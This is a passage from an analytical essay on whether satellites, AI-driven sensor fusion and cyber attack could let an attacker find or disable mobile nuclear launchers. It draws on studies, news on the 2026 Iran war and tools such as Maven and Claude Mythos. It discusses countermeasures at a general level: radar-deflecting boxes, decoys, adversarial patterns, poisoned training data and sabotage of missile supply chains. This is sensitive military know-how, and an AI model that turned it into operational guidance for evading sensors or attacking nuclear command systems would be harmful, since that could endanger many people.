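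Anything tall beside the road can block a satellite's view of a launcher. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, a satellite on that side must be at least 51 degrees above the horizon to see it. Ground moving target indication (GMTI) radar also fails when the satellite is more than 70 degrees up, because the echo from the ground directly below is too strong. Together, these limits leave the satellite less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. Its odds are slightly better beside hillsides with a 45-degree slope, while trees on both sides of the road hide the launcher almost completely.

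The launcher's direction matters too, since GMTI measures only movement towards or away from the satellite. A launcher driving parallel to the satellite's path disappears from the radar for between 36 and 100 seconds as the satellite passes, and can travel up to 560 metres in that time. Nearly every turn creates a similar gap. If the launcher turns at a busy junction, the radar may not be able to tell which of the reappearing vehicles is the launcher. A crew that could predict the satellite's path precisely might choose a route that kept the launcher invisible to the radar for the satellite's whole 13-minute pass.

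Finally, China could make the launchers reflect less radar. Li proposed covering each one with a box whose flat sides deflect the beam away from the satellite. This would reduce the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, so a satellite would have to be closer to detect it. The table shows how many satellites the United States would then need to maintain the same coverage.

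| Launcher's radar cross-section | Detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² (no box) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 m² | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

These calculations assume an ideal box, and Li accepted that the front of a truck would be harder to shield. But even the modest reduction to 2 square metres more than doubles the number of satellites needed. Li concluded that neither country could be confident of winning this contest, and advised China to move its missiles occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather, and to store the warheads elsewhere.

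### MacDonald's simulated constellations

Li took the American constellation as given. MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2021, worked out how large it would have to be. (Thomas MacDonald had co-written the 2018 letter that criticised Lieber and Press.)

MacDonald designed a set of radar constellations and ran many randomised simulations to see how often each would detect a launcher. A second model estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about the launcher's position. MacDonald then calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the whole area where the launcher might be. Fewer detections mean a larger area and therefore more warheads. MacDonald modelled attacks on an equal and on a weaker opponent, with forces based on real ones, to find how many satellites would make tracking good enough for an attack.

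Tracking mobile missile launchers would take an estimated 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Countermeasures that were cheap or already available could still defeat the system. MacDonald therefore thought it unlikely that present or future radar satellites would seriously undermine the survivability of mobile missiles.

The price was consistent with earlier official estimates. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a constellation of 21 large radar satellites, which Fetter and Sankaran report would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles in a given area 67 per cent of the time. Imaging an area 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite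 would have cost about $1 billion.

### Do cheaper satellites change the result?

Fifty satellites is no longer a large number, because the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates American spy satellites, has put hundreds of small ones into low orbit in the past few years. Machi reported in May 2026 that these satellites now help to track vehicles on the ground (*NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*).

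The satellites launched so far for the Space Force and NRO's joint tracking project differ from the constellation that MacDonald modelled. They carry optical sensors and "a low-end radar capability", according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to ‘enable’ GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025). The first satellites built specifically for GMTI are due in 2028. In AFA's *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), the transcript of a February panel, Dan Stewart of the NRO said that the agency could already extract a lot of moving-target data from satellites in orbit and planned to launch a GMTI demonstration later that year.

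The Space Force activated a squadron in July 2026 to track moving targets. *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre 2026) describes a planned constellation of hundreds of satellites that would watch the whole world continuously. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon said on the AFA panel that the radar aircraft that used to do this work could cover two areas the size of West Virginia at a time.

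MacDonald's price also looks too high now. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that one of these satellites surveys about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large ones in the Congressional Budget Office study. About 5,000 of them would therefore match 50 large satellites, at a cost of $25 billion to $50 billion. Launching them at $1,500 a kilogram, the price on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, would add less than $1 billion, compared with over $27 billion on the Space Shuttle.

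This comparison is rough because it leaves out operating costs and replacements, and because slow vehicles may require a larger antenna than a small satellite can carry. But recent contracts and budgets also suggest that the cost is more likely to be tens of billions of dollars than hundreds of billions. In a separate programme to track aircraft from orbit, the Space Force awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion for an initial constellation, due by 2028 (Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*). For ground tracking, the Space Force requested just over $1 billion in research and development funding for 2026. Congress approved $719 million of this and moved some of the rest to procurement (Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*).

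Large numbers of satellites also defeat some of the countermeasures. A launcher driving across one satellite's line of sight is moving towards or away from another, so Li's trick with parallel routes stops working when several satellites observe it. Tall buildings also give less protection. With about 460 satellites spread evenly at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, an average of one at any moment would be at the right height in the sky to see between Li's three-storey buildings. Hundreds of satellites would also be much harder to shoot down than 50, and the United States could quickly replace those it lost.

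Other countermeasures work against any number of satellites. No radar in orbit can see a launcher in a tunnel, and a launcher under dense trees is nearly as safe. A crew can wait in either place for days and drive only briefly. Defenders can also jam the radar or cover their launchers with radar-absorbing material. MacDonald's finding about cheap countermeasures therefore holds up better than the findings about numbers and cost, although crews now have fewer chances to move safely.

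*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier research underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers because it implicitly assumed that crews would operate them badly. Simple operational changes would keep the missiles survivable, even against several kinds of sensor working together. This shows what a competent force could do, but not whether Russian, Chinese or North Korean crews are that careful. Foreign intelligence agencies probably know more about that than the public does.

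The strongest argument that mobile launchers can be tracked relies on more than satellites. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) accepts that no single technology will be enough, but expects AI to combine satellite images with drone video, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers. Trees hide a launcher from radar, but a soldier's phone may still reveal its location.

Satellites may also matter before the launchers have hidden. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker who sees crews preparing to leave their garrisons may believe it has a last chance to destroy the launchers. Seeing these preparations requires only a timely look at a known base, not the ability to track launchers.

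### Can software recognise a launcher?

An attacker that follows a launcher from its garrison has to recognise it again only when the track is interrupted. There are also far too many images for people to examine. Stewart told the AFA panel that the data would be overwhelming without machine learning and automatic target recognition, and Gagnon said that the Space Force was still developing the algorithms with industry.

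Since the 2010s, neural networks have distinguished ten types of vehicle with more than 99 per cent accuracy on MSTAR, a public collection of American military radar images. But each image shows one vehicle near the centre, in the open, and the training and test images come from very similar settings. As with the ship recordings used to test sonar software, the network only has to identify the type of target, without having to find a rare one among ordinary traffic.

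Suppose a recognition program mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers. If the attacker loses sight of a launcher for a minute among 20 trucks, the program will probably rule out all 20 and identify the launcher. If the attacker has to search a country with 200,000 trucks on its roads, the same program will mistake 2,000 of them for launchers. Recognition software is therefore much better at finding a launcher again after a short gap in tracking than at finding one that has been missing for a day.

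Disguise could defeat satellite tracking. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common articulated truck and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of such trucks on Soviet highways. They add that a state may never practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker could not be confident that its software would work in a war. But the defender's crews may use a disguise badly if they have not practised with it.

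### Missiles on trains

A missile can also be disguised on a railway by carrying it in what looks like a goods wagon. North Korea fired two ballistic missiles from a train on 15 September 2021. Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* notes that only the Soviet Union and Russia were previously known to have adopted rail-mobile missiles. India tested a missile from a rail launcher in September 2025.

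Trains can carry much heavier missiles than trucks, but they cannot leave the track. On a line without junctions, a train moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere along 76 kilometres of track after 38 minutes, the revisit time plus the missile flight in the earlier example. With Li's figures, 14 warheads would cover that length, compared with about 134 for the roads a truck could have reached. The attacker also knows where every line runs, and a moving train is easy for GMTI to detect. The missile's safety therefore depends on how many other trains are running and how many junctions and tunnels are within reach, which makes rail basing more promising for Russia or India than for North Korea.

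## Can AI turn sightings into strikes, and can it be deceived?

Data fusion lets an attacker combine reports from satellites, drones and intercepted radio signals when no single report is strong enough to justify a strike. It can also lead the attacker to aim at a decoy that several sensors have reported.

### From separate reports to a target

The software first has to work out which reports describe the same vehicle. Suppose two satellites each report ten heavy vehicles in one district. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair the two lists, but a computer can quickly find the best one by scoring how well each pair agrees in position, speed and size. With three or more lists the problem is much harder, and no known method guarantees the best match in a reasonable time once the lists are long. If the software confuses a launcher with a lorry at a junction, it may keep giving precise positions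 for the lorry as if it were the launcher.

Next, the software updates a map of probabilities. Say a launcher is equally likely to be at any of 100 hiding places, so each site starts at 1 per cent. A sensor that looks at a site reports a launcher 80 per cent of the time if one is there, and 5 per cent of the time if the site is empty. A report is therefore 16 times as likely from the right site as from an empty one, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds that the launcher is there from 1:99 to 16:99, a 14 per cent chance. A second report from a different sensor with the same error rates raises the chance to 72 per cent, and a third to 98 per cent. If the launcher may have moved between reports, the software must also spread the probability along the roads it could have taken.

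The map helps the attacker decide where to send the next sensor. After two reports from one site, the attacker should probably send a drone to check it. If the drone has the same error rates and detects nothing, the chance that the target is there falls from 72 to 35 per cent, and the chances for the other sites rise.

The last step is to choose a weapon for each target. S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem of allocating weapons to targets is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The blogger smu160 uses this result in *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* to argue that missile defence is at a structural disadvantage. The result matters less to someone planning a strike, who can usually make do with a plan that is good but not optimal.

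The odds in this example are right only if the sensors' errors are independent. If the same dummy vehicle fools both the radar and the camera, the second report adds no information, but the software still multiplies the odds by 16.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The US military already does much of this with the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. In 2024, the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. A user selects one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance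 of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He also says in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. He runs the programme and gave no measurements to support this, but the number of strikes makes a large gain in speed believable.

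Maven also used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Commanders could ask the combined system for a list of, say, missile batteries ranked by importance, and after an attack it could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes this and gives a White House breakdown of the 13,000 targets, which include more than 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 for industry. Factories and headquarters don't move, so the total mostly measures how fast the Americans could plan strikes. Neither Stanley nor CSIS says how many mobile launchers Maven found.

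Faster planning does not correct bad data. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare cites a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played a role. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to check whether a map is out of date, even with many teams sharing the work.

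### How many launchers did the attackers destroy?

The best combat evidence on mobile launchers comes from two campaigns against Iran. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, one-third of Iran's force, in 12 days. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles and later waves only tens. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, calls Israel's campaign arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers. The coalition that hunted Iraqi Scuds in 1991 had no confirmed successes.

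In 2026 Israel claimed much more. It said Iran had lost 60 per cent of its launchers after about a week, and roughly two-thirds a week later. *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting of this slowdown. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) explains that Israel believed it had destroyed one-third of the launchers and damaged another third too badly to use, which left about 160 of an estimated 500. By late March a senior Israeli officer put Iran's losses at more than 335 launchers and 70 per cent of its launch capacity, according to *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

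American intelligence was less optimistic. In early April, CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported an assessment that about half of the launchers were intact, possibly including some buried and out of reach. The Pentagon called the story "completely wrong", according to Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026). By early May, after a ceasefire, estimates were higher. A US official said that Iran retained about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and had reopened almost all of its underground stores (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The New York Times put the figure at about 70 per cent, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran 'retains significant missile capacity' contrary to Trump claims* (2026).

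Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. In a hypothetical case, Iran begins with 480 launchers, and bombing wrecks 160, traps 160 behind collapsed tunnel entrances and misses 160. Only 160 could then fire that night, but 320 would be usable after Iran dug out the trapped ones. Counting the trapped launchers as survivors rather than losses would explain how the estimate of surviving launchers could rise without Iran building any.

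It probably doesn't explain everything. If 70 to 75 per cent of the launchers survived, the attackers permanently destroyed at most 30 per cent, a little less than the third Israel claimed to have destroyed outright by mid-March. Israel may have counted some decoys or repairable vehicles. The size of the original force is also uncertain. The Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026) quotes an Israeli estimate of 410 to 440 launchers. Losing 335 would be 82 per cent of 410 but only 67 per cent of 500.

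Both governments had an interest in announcing success, and the less flattering figures come from unnamed officials. Satellite images, which outsiders can check more easily, support the view that Iran recovered a good deal. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites hit by US and Israeli* (2026) reports that the strikes buried the entrance to a missile base at Dezful and that crews were digging out the tunnels within months.

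### How much of this was AI?

Hoffmann gives three likely reasons for the success against launchers, and none of them is AI. Drones could circle over Iran almost unopposed and watch continuously. Israel and the United States probably knew the storage bases and the routes out of them before the war. And Iran had put its missiles in large underground bunkers, so the drones could wait for launchers to come out.

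Drones appear to have filmed most of the strike videos that the US command released, according to FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War*. These were large, slow aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which can follow a vehicle, mark it with a laser, and either attack it or guide another aircraft's bomb to it. They could operate deep inside Iran because American aircraft had local control of the air, though the United States still lost up to 11 of the drones.

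Human spies and smugglers may have mattered as much. Israel spent years gathering intelligence before its June 2025 strikes on Iran and smuggled attack drones into the country. That same month, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine's security service hid small drones in cargo trucks and launched them at Russian airfields. CSIS reports that they hit about 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine did this without controlling the air over Russia, but the aircraft were parked in the open.

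AI sorted what the drones and spies collected, and it also sped up warnings to drone crews. HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* reports that one set of tools passed crews top-secret warnings of Iranian threats, a job that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. The software depended on the drones and pre-war intelligence for nearly all its data. Without it, the attackers would probably have found many of the same launchers more slowly, and they could have tolerated some delay because they had weeks. A disarming strike would have hours at most, so the time AI saves would matter much more there than it did in Iran.

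### Would it work against nuclear launchers?

The Israeli figures are impressive for a conventional war, but similar results would be disastrous for a country attempting a disarming strike. If an attacker destroyed 60 of a nuclear power's 100 mobile launchers in a week, the crews of the other 40 would have had a week to fire. Progress was also slow after the first week, which suggests that the attackers hit the easiest targets first. On 26 March, nearly four weeks into the war, Iran still launched 15 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates in one day.

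By then, a Pentagon official told Stewart and colleagues, Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 per cent. Part of the drop may have come from crews saving their launchers or losing contact with headquarters. A government can tolerate the remaining 10 per cent if the warheads are conventional. Trapping launchers underground also helps against conventional missiles because it gives the government time to intercept missiles, bomb factories and negotiate, but a nuclear crew that digs its launcher out a week later can still destroy a city.

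Iran's crews also had to come out and fire repeatedly, giving away a position with each launch, whereas a nuclear launcher may only need to fire once. The drones would be much harder to use against Russia or China, and CSIS notes that the United States could not count on air superiority in a war with China. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts attacks on more than 40 sites of Iran's ballistic missile industry, which will hamper it for years. Similar strikes would do little to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, because it would use missiles it had already built.

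Some differences favour the attacker. The bombs dropped on Iran had to hit a launcher or its tunnel entrance, whereas a nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher from kilometres away and could bury an entrance much more thoroughly. A government desperate enough to attempt a disarming strike would also accept heavier losses of drones and aircraft. These advantages reduce the precision an attacker needs, but the attacker would still have to find nearly every launcher at the start, and neither campaign came close to doing so.

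### Tunnels and decoys

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into "hiding the true" and "showing the false", and *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) applies this distinction to AI. A country can hide its real missile launchers with camouflage nets and tunnels, and use decoys and fake radio traffic to suggest launchers where there are none.

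Iran's experience suggests that tunnels protect launchers well but do a poor job of keeping them usable. A bunker conceals what is inside, but an attacker who knows where its entrances are can easily watch them. Many small shelters would be less vulnerable to this than a few big ones. Extra exits would also help, especially if the defender kept some sealed until it needed them, because the attacker would have to find and block every one.

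Decoys undermine the process of fusing sensor reports. In the earlier example, the launcher could be at any of 100 sites. Suppose the defender has put perfect decoys at nine of the others. The table shows the chance that the real launcher is at a given site after one or more sensors have reported a launcher there.

| Reports from the site | No decoys | Nine perfect decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
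| One | 14% | 6% |
| Two | 72% | 10% |
| Three | 98% | 10% |

Adding sensors soon stops helping if there are nine decoys for each real launcher. The sensors can establish that something is at a site, but the chance that it is the real launcher never rises above one in ten. The attacker then has to strike all ten sites or risk missing the launcher.

Perfect decoys are expensive, though. An inflatable dummy may fool a camera, but an infrared sensor will show that its engine is cold. A good decoy has to reflect radar like a launcher, give off heat, transmit by radio and leave tracks, and the defender has to move it with a plausible convoy. Sensor fusion is very effective against a decoy that fails in one of these respects.

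An attacker with imperfect software must choose between striking more targets and missing some launchers. Suppose there are 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the software recognises 90 per cent of the decoys but also mistakes 5 per cent of the launchers for decoys. The target list shrinks from 1,000 to 185, so the attacker needs far fewer warheads, but five launchers are left untouched. The attacker can set the software to rule out fewer targets, but then the list grows again.

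Deception does not work if the attacker can predict it. If a defender always sends false radio signals from the site without the launcher, an attacker choosing between two sites will learn to bomb the quiet one. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) finds that, in the extreme case of its model, the best policy is to send true and false information equally often, at random. The attacker then learns nothing from the signals. Crews may find this hard to accept, because they would sometimes have to transmit from the real launcher.

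### Fooling the software

A defender can also exploit how neural networks classify images. A network adds up evidence from all the pixels, so changing each one slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer can shift the total a long way, even if a person sees no difference.

Altering a digital image to fool a neural network is easier than altering a truck in a field. The defender usually can't edit the attacker's images, so it has to put the pattern on the vehicle with paint, panels or netting. An 18-metre launcher covers only about 180 pixels in a half-metre satellite image, which leaves little room for a subtle pattern. The pattern also has to work from many angles, and paint that confuses a camera may not affect radar. The defender probably doesn't know what network the attacker uses, either.

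China's army is training to deceive AI, according to Singer and Graham (2025) in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. Its troops practise changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them, and they learn to feed junk data into an opponent's systems.

Corrupting the attacker's training data may work better than disguising trucks with paint. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe a technique in which one neural network generates fakes and another tries to spot them, so that both improve. They think it could produce realistic sensor signatures of important military targets. A state could mix such fakes into its real radio traffic for years, leaving an opponent with no clean examples from which to learn the difference.

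There is little combat evidence on any of this. FPRI found two videos of American drones helping to destroy an Iranian jammer meant to interfere with drones, and concluded that the jammer was not very effective. But the US command chose which videos to release and was unlikely to publish its failures.

### Does AI help the hider more?

Edward Geist doubts that computers can lift the fog of war, and his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* makes the fullest case for this view. Lin (2025), a review also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, sets out Geist's two reasons. First, reports may be wrong or planted. To decide which ones to ignore, an attacker needs a theory of where the errors come from, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't supply it. Second, working out what a large mass of reports implies can take far more computing time as reports are added, so even a very powerful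 computer may not finish before the launchers move.

The argument from bad data is stronger than the one from computing time. Results about computing time concern the worst case, and Lin points out that real battlefields may be easier. Software can also look for an approximate answer, which is often much quicker. But in a disarming strike, a method that guarantees at least half of the best possible result might locate only 50 launchers where a perfect calculation would have located 100. Most methods do better in practice than they guarantee, but the attacker would have to be sure beforehand that this one would.

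Geist also expects the defender to respond. The defender can freely study its own launchers and test decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess what the defender will do in a war. When radar made bombers visible, they began flying low and dropping radar-reflecting chaff, and Lin expects mobile launchers and submarines to adopt countermeasures too.

Many analysts disagree. Lin quotes James Johnson's argument that AI could make hunting mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before", and Rose Gottemoeller's fear that widespread sensors and data analysis are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Bracken reports that the United States, China and Russia are sharply increasing investment in hunting mobile missiles.

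The best argument on this side is that the defender has to keep up the deception everywhere and all the time. One decoy that never refuels could give it away, and AI is well suited to noticing such lapses. A spy in the missile brigade will not mistake a decoy for a launcher. The defender also doesn't know what secret sensors the attacker has, so a decoy that passes all the defender's own tests may still fail to fool the attacker.

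RAND's report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) supports Geist's view. It examines hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and recommends that the US military use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report's "fog of war machines" would coordinate decoys, move forces while no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes let the enemy see real units to add to the confusion. RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists the report among his publications, so it develops his argument and doesn't independently confirm it.

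The argument is more persuasive for nuclear launchers than for the armies and air forces that RAND mostly discusses. An army that saved only a tenth of its tanks through deception would lose the war, but a nuclear power that saved ten of its 100 launchers could still destroy ten cities. Geist is probably right about the mobile launchers of a large, competent force, but less clearly right about those of a small force that foreign intelligence has penetrated.

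Deception that saves the launchers may still fail to deter an attack. An attacker tricked into believing it has found every launcher may strike, and learn of its mistake only when the surviving launchers fire. Decoys that leave the attacker with too many targets are safer in this respect than camouflage so good that the attacker never suspects a launcher is there.

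## Could cyber and electronic attack disable nuclear forces?

An attacker that cannot find every launcher might try to stop the remaining crews from firing. It could use a cyber attack to corrupt or disable the software a nuclear force depends on, or an electronic attack to jam radio and radar signals or send false ones. Either could affect many weapons at once, including some whose locations the attacker does not know.

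### What would such an attack aim at?

Leaders learn of an attack and order a response through sensors, headquarters and communication links known together as nuclear command, control and communications. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that the American network has more than 150 separate systems.

A cyber or electronic attack could target the order to launch. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed a programme called Canopy Wing, which an East German intelligence officer learned about from stolen documents. According to *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), its reported elements included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false commands to aircraft and submarines.

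An attacker could also target the warning sensors, because a country that sees no attack coming cannot launch on warning. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that modern sensor networks have so many different instruments that disabling a few makes little difference. The centres that combine the sensors' data are more tempting targets, and feeding them false data may be easier than shutting them down. Many of these centres also serve conventional forces, so an attack on them could escalate a conventional war.

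The missiles are a third target. If many of them contain the same chip, an attacker could disable a whole class of weapons by introducing a defect during the chip's manufacture. Schneider considers this the most dangerous kind of cyber attack on a nuclear force, but also the most difficult, because infiltrating a supply chain takes years of planning.

### The case for taking the threat seriously

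Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit, but their depth does not protect the software inside from cyber attack.

Gartzke and Lindsay note that faulty components and loose circuits have caused false alarms at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Someone also once loaded a training tape that simulated a nuclear war into the live system. They reason that what can happen by mistake must be at least technically possible on purpose. But NORAD's staff caught these errors, and an attacker would have to cause one that the staff did not catch in time.

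The effects of a successful attack would probably be temporary. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have used Canopy Wing without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would eventually have restored its communications. Winter-Levy likewise suggests that a cyber attack could buy time for the rest of a disarming strike.

How long an attacker must interrupt command and control depends on the weapons. Half an hour could defeat launch on warning and leave missiles in their silos when the warheads arrived, but it would do almost nothing against submarines at sea. In Stefanick's bastion example, the hunters had only about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five missile submarines within 60 days, so the attacker would have to block orders to the submarines for months.

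### Why others doubt it

Jon Lindsay argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* that most nuclear powers have some ability to penetrate an opponent's command systems, but he stresses that it is very hard to gain remote access and secretly keep control of it.

An attacker who has gained access to a system may lose it if the defender discovers the intrusion or happens to replace the equipment. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Gartzke and Lindsay report that engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of the worm's discovery. Stuxnet's operators could also attack the same plant repeatedly, whereas an attack on a nuclear force has to work the first time.

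The attacker cannot rehearse on the real target either. Winter-Levy points out that a test might look like the start of a disarming strike. The attacker would have to practice on a replica, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network.

Backups make the task harder still if they differ. Suppose a government can send launch orders by five routes that use different equipment and software. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five, if the attempts are independent. If all five depend on the same faulty component, a single attack could block them all, and the chance goes back up to 90 per cent. Schneider therefore warns against standardised parts, even though they are cheaper and easier to control.

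Finally, a state can arrange to retaliate without a new order. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. President Eisenhower authorized certain US commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* quotes his instruction to use this authority with "the utmost discretion and understanding".

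Such arrangements make cutting communications much less useful, but they increase the danger of an unauthorised or mistaken launch. They also do not help if the crew needs a code that only headquarters can supply, or if the attacker has sabotaged the missile itself.

### American efforts against North Korean missiles

The best-known attempt to disable another country's missiles this way is American. US officials call the approach "left of launch" because on a timeline the attack comes before or at liftoff. The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017) traces it to President George W. Bush, who expanded efforts to plant defective parts in North Korea's missile supply chain. In early 2014 President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic attacks, hoping to wreck test launches in their first seconds.

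Many North Korean missiles then failed. The intermediate-range Musudan was the worst, failing in 88 per cent of its flight tests. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* compares this with Russia's 13 per cent failure rate with the same type of missile.

Comparing the two rates is misleading, because Russia had far more experience with the design. Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, attributes the failures to the number of new missiles North Korea was developing, and notes that many of its new solid-fuelled missiles were working well. There were also few tests. Seven failures in eight tests would give a rate of 88 per cent. If a new missile had a 70 per cent chance of failing without sabotage, at least seven of eight tests would fail about a quarter of the time.

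Outsiders cannot tell from North Korea's failed missile tests whether American sabotage caused them, because effective sabotage looks like an engineering fault. The New York Times agreed to withhold details of the American methods so that North Korea would not learn how to defeat them, and North Korea had reason to hide what its investigators found. Advocates of the programme believed that it had delayed a North Korean intercontinental missile by several years. If it did, that delay had ended by July 2017, when North Korea successfully tested one.

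Even proof that the sabotage worked would be weak evidence that cyber attacks could disarm a country. Spoiling some test flights can slow a development programme, but in a war the United States would have to stop nearly every missile, and crews would fire them from mobile launchers at times of their own choosing. Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) describes US cyber attacks on Iranian weapons systems during a confrontation that year, which aimed to prevent launches against US forces in the region. The absence of launches would not have proved that the attacks worked, because Iran might have decided not to fire.

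### What AI changes

Until recently, finding an unknown flaw in software was slow work for skilled specialists. An AI system first found one in 2024, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, and through most of 2025 reports of such discoveries stayed in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 unknown flaws.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a more capable model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into longer attacks. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave a version to selected companies so that they could find the flaws in their own products before attackers did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos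 Is an Inflection Point for AI* lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the members.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it. People still have to write, test and install each fix, and until they do, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, many could remain unfixed for some time.

These flaws are in ordinary software, which anyone can obtain and examine. Most nuclear networks have no direct connection to the internet, and much of their software is secret. An AI system cannot search code it cannot access, and finding a flaw does not give the attacker a way into the network. AI therefore helps an attacker most where a nuclear system contains commercial software or where spies have already stolen the code.

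Modernisation may create more openings for attack. The United States has committed more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue command equipment with digital technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) predicts that the change will improve speed and resilience but also create new vulnerabilities.

Governments are also adding AI to systems that support nuclear weapons, including those for intelligence analysis and targeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that the usual assumption that engineers can adequately test a technology may not hold for AI. Schneider says that programs that sort warning data are especially easy to mislead, and that operators who discover a small manipulation may stop trusting any of the system's output.

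### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

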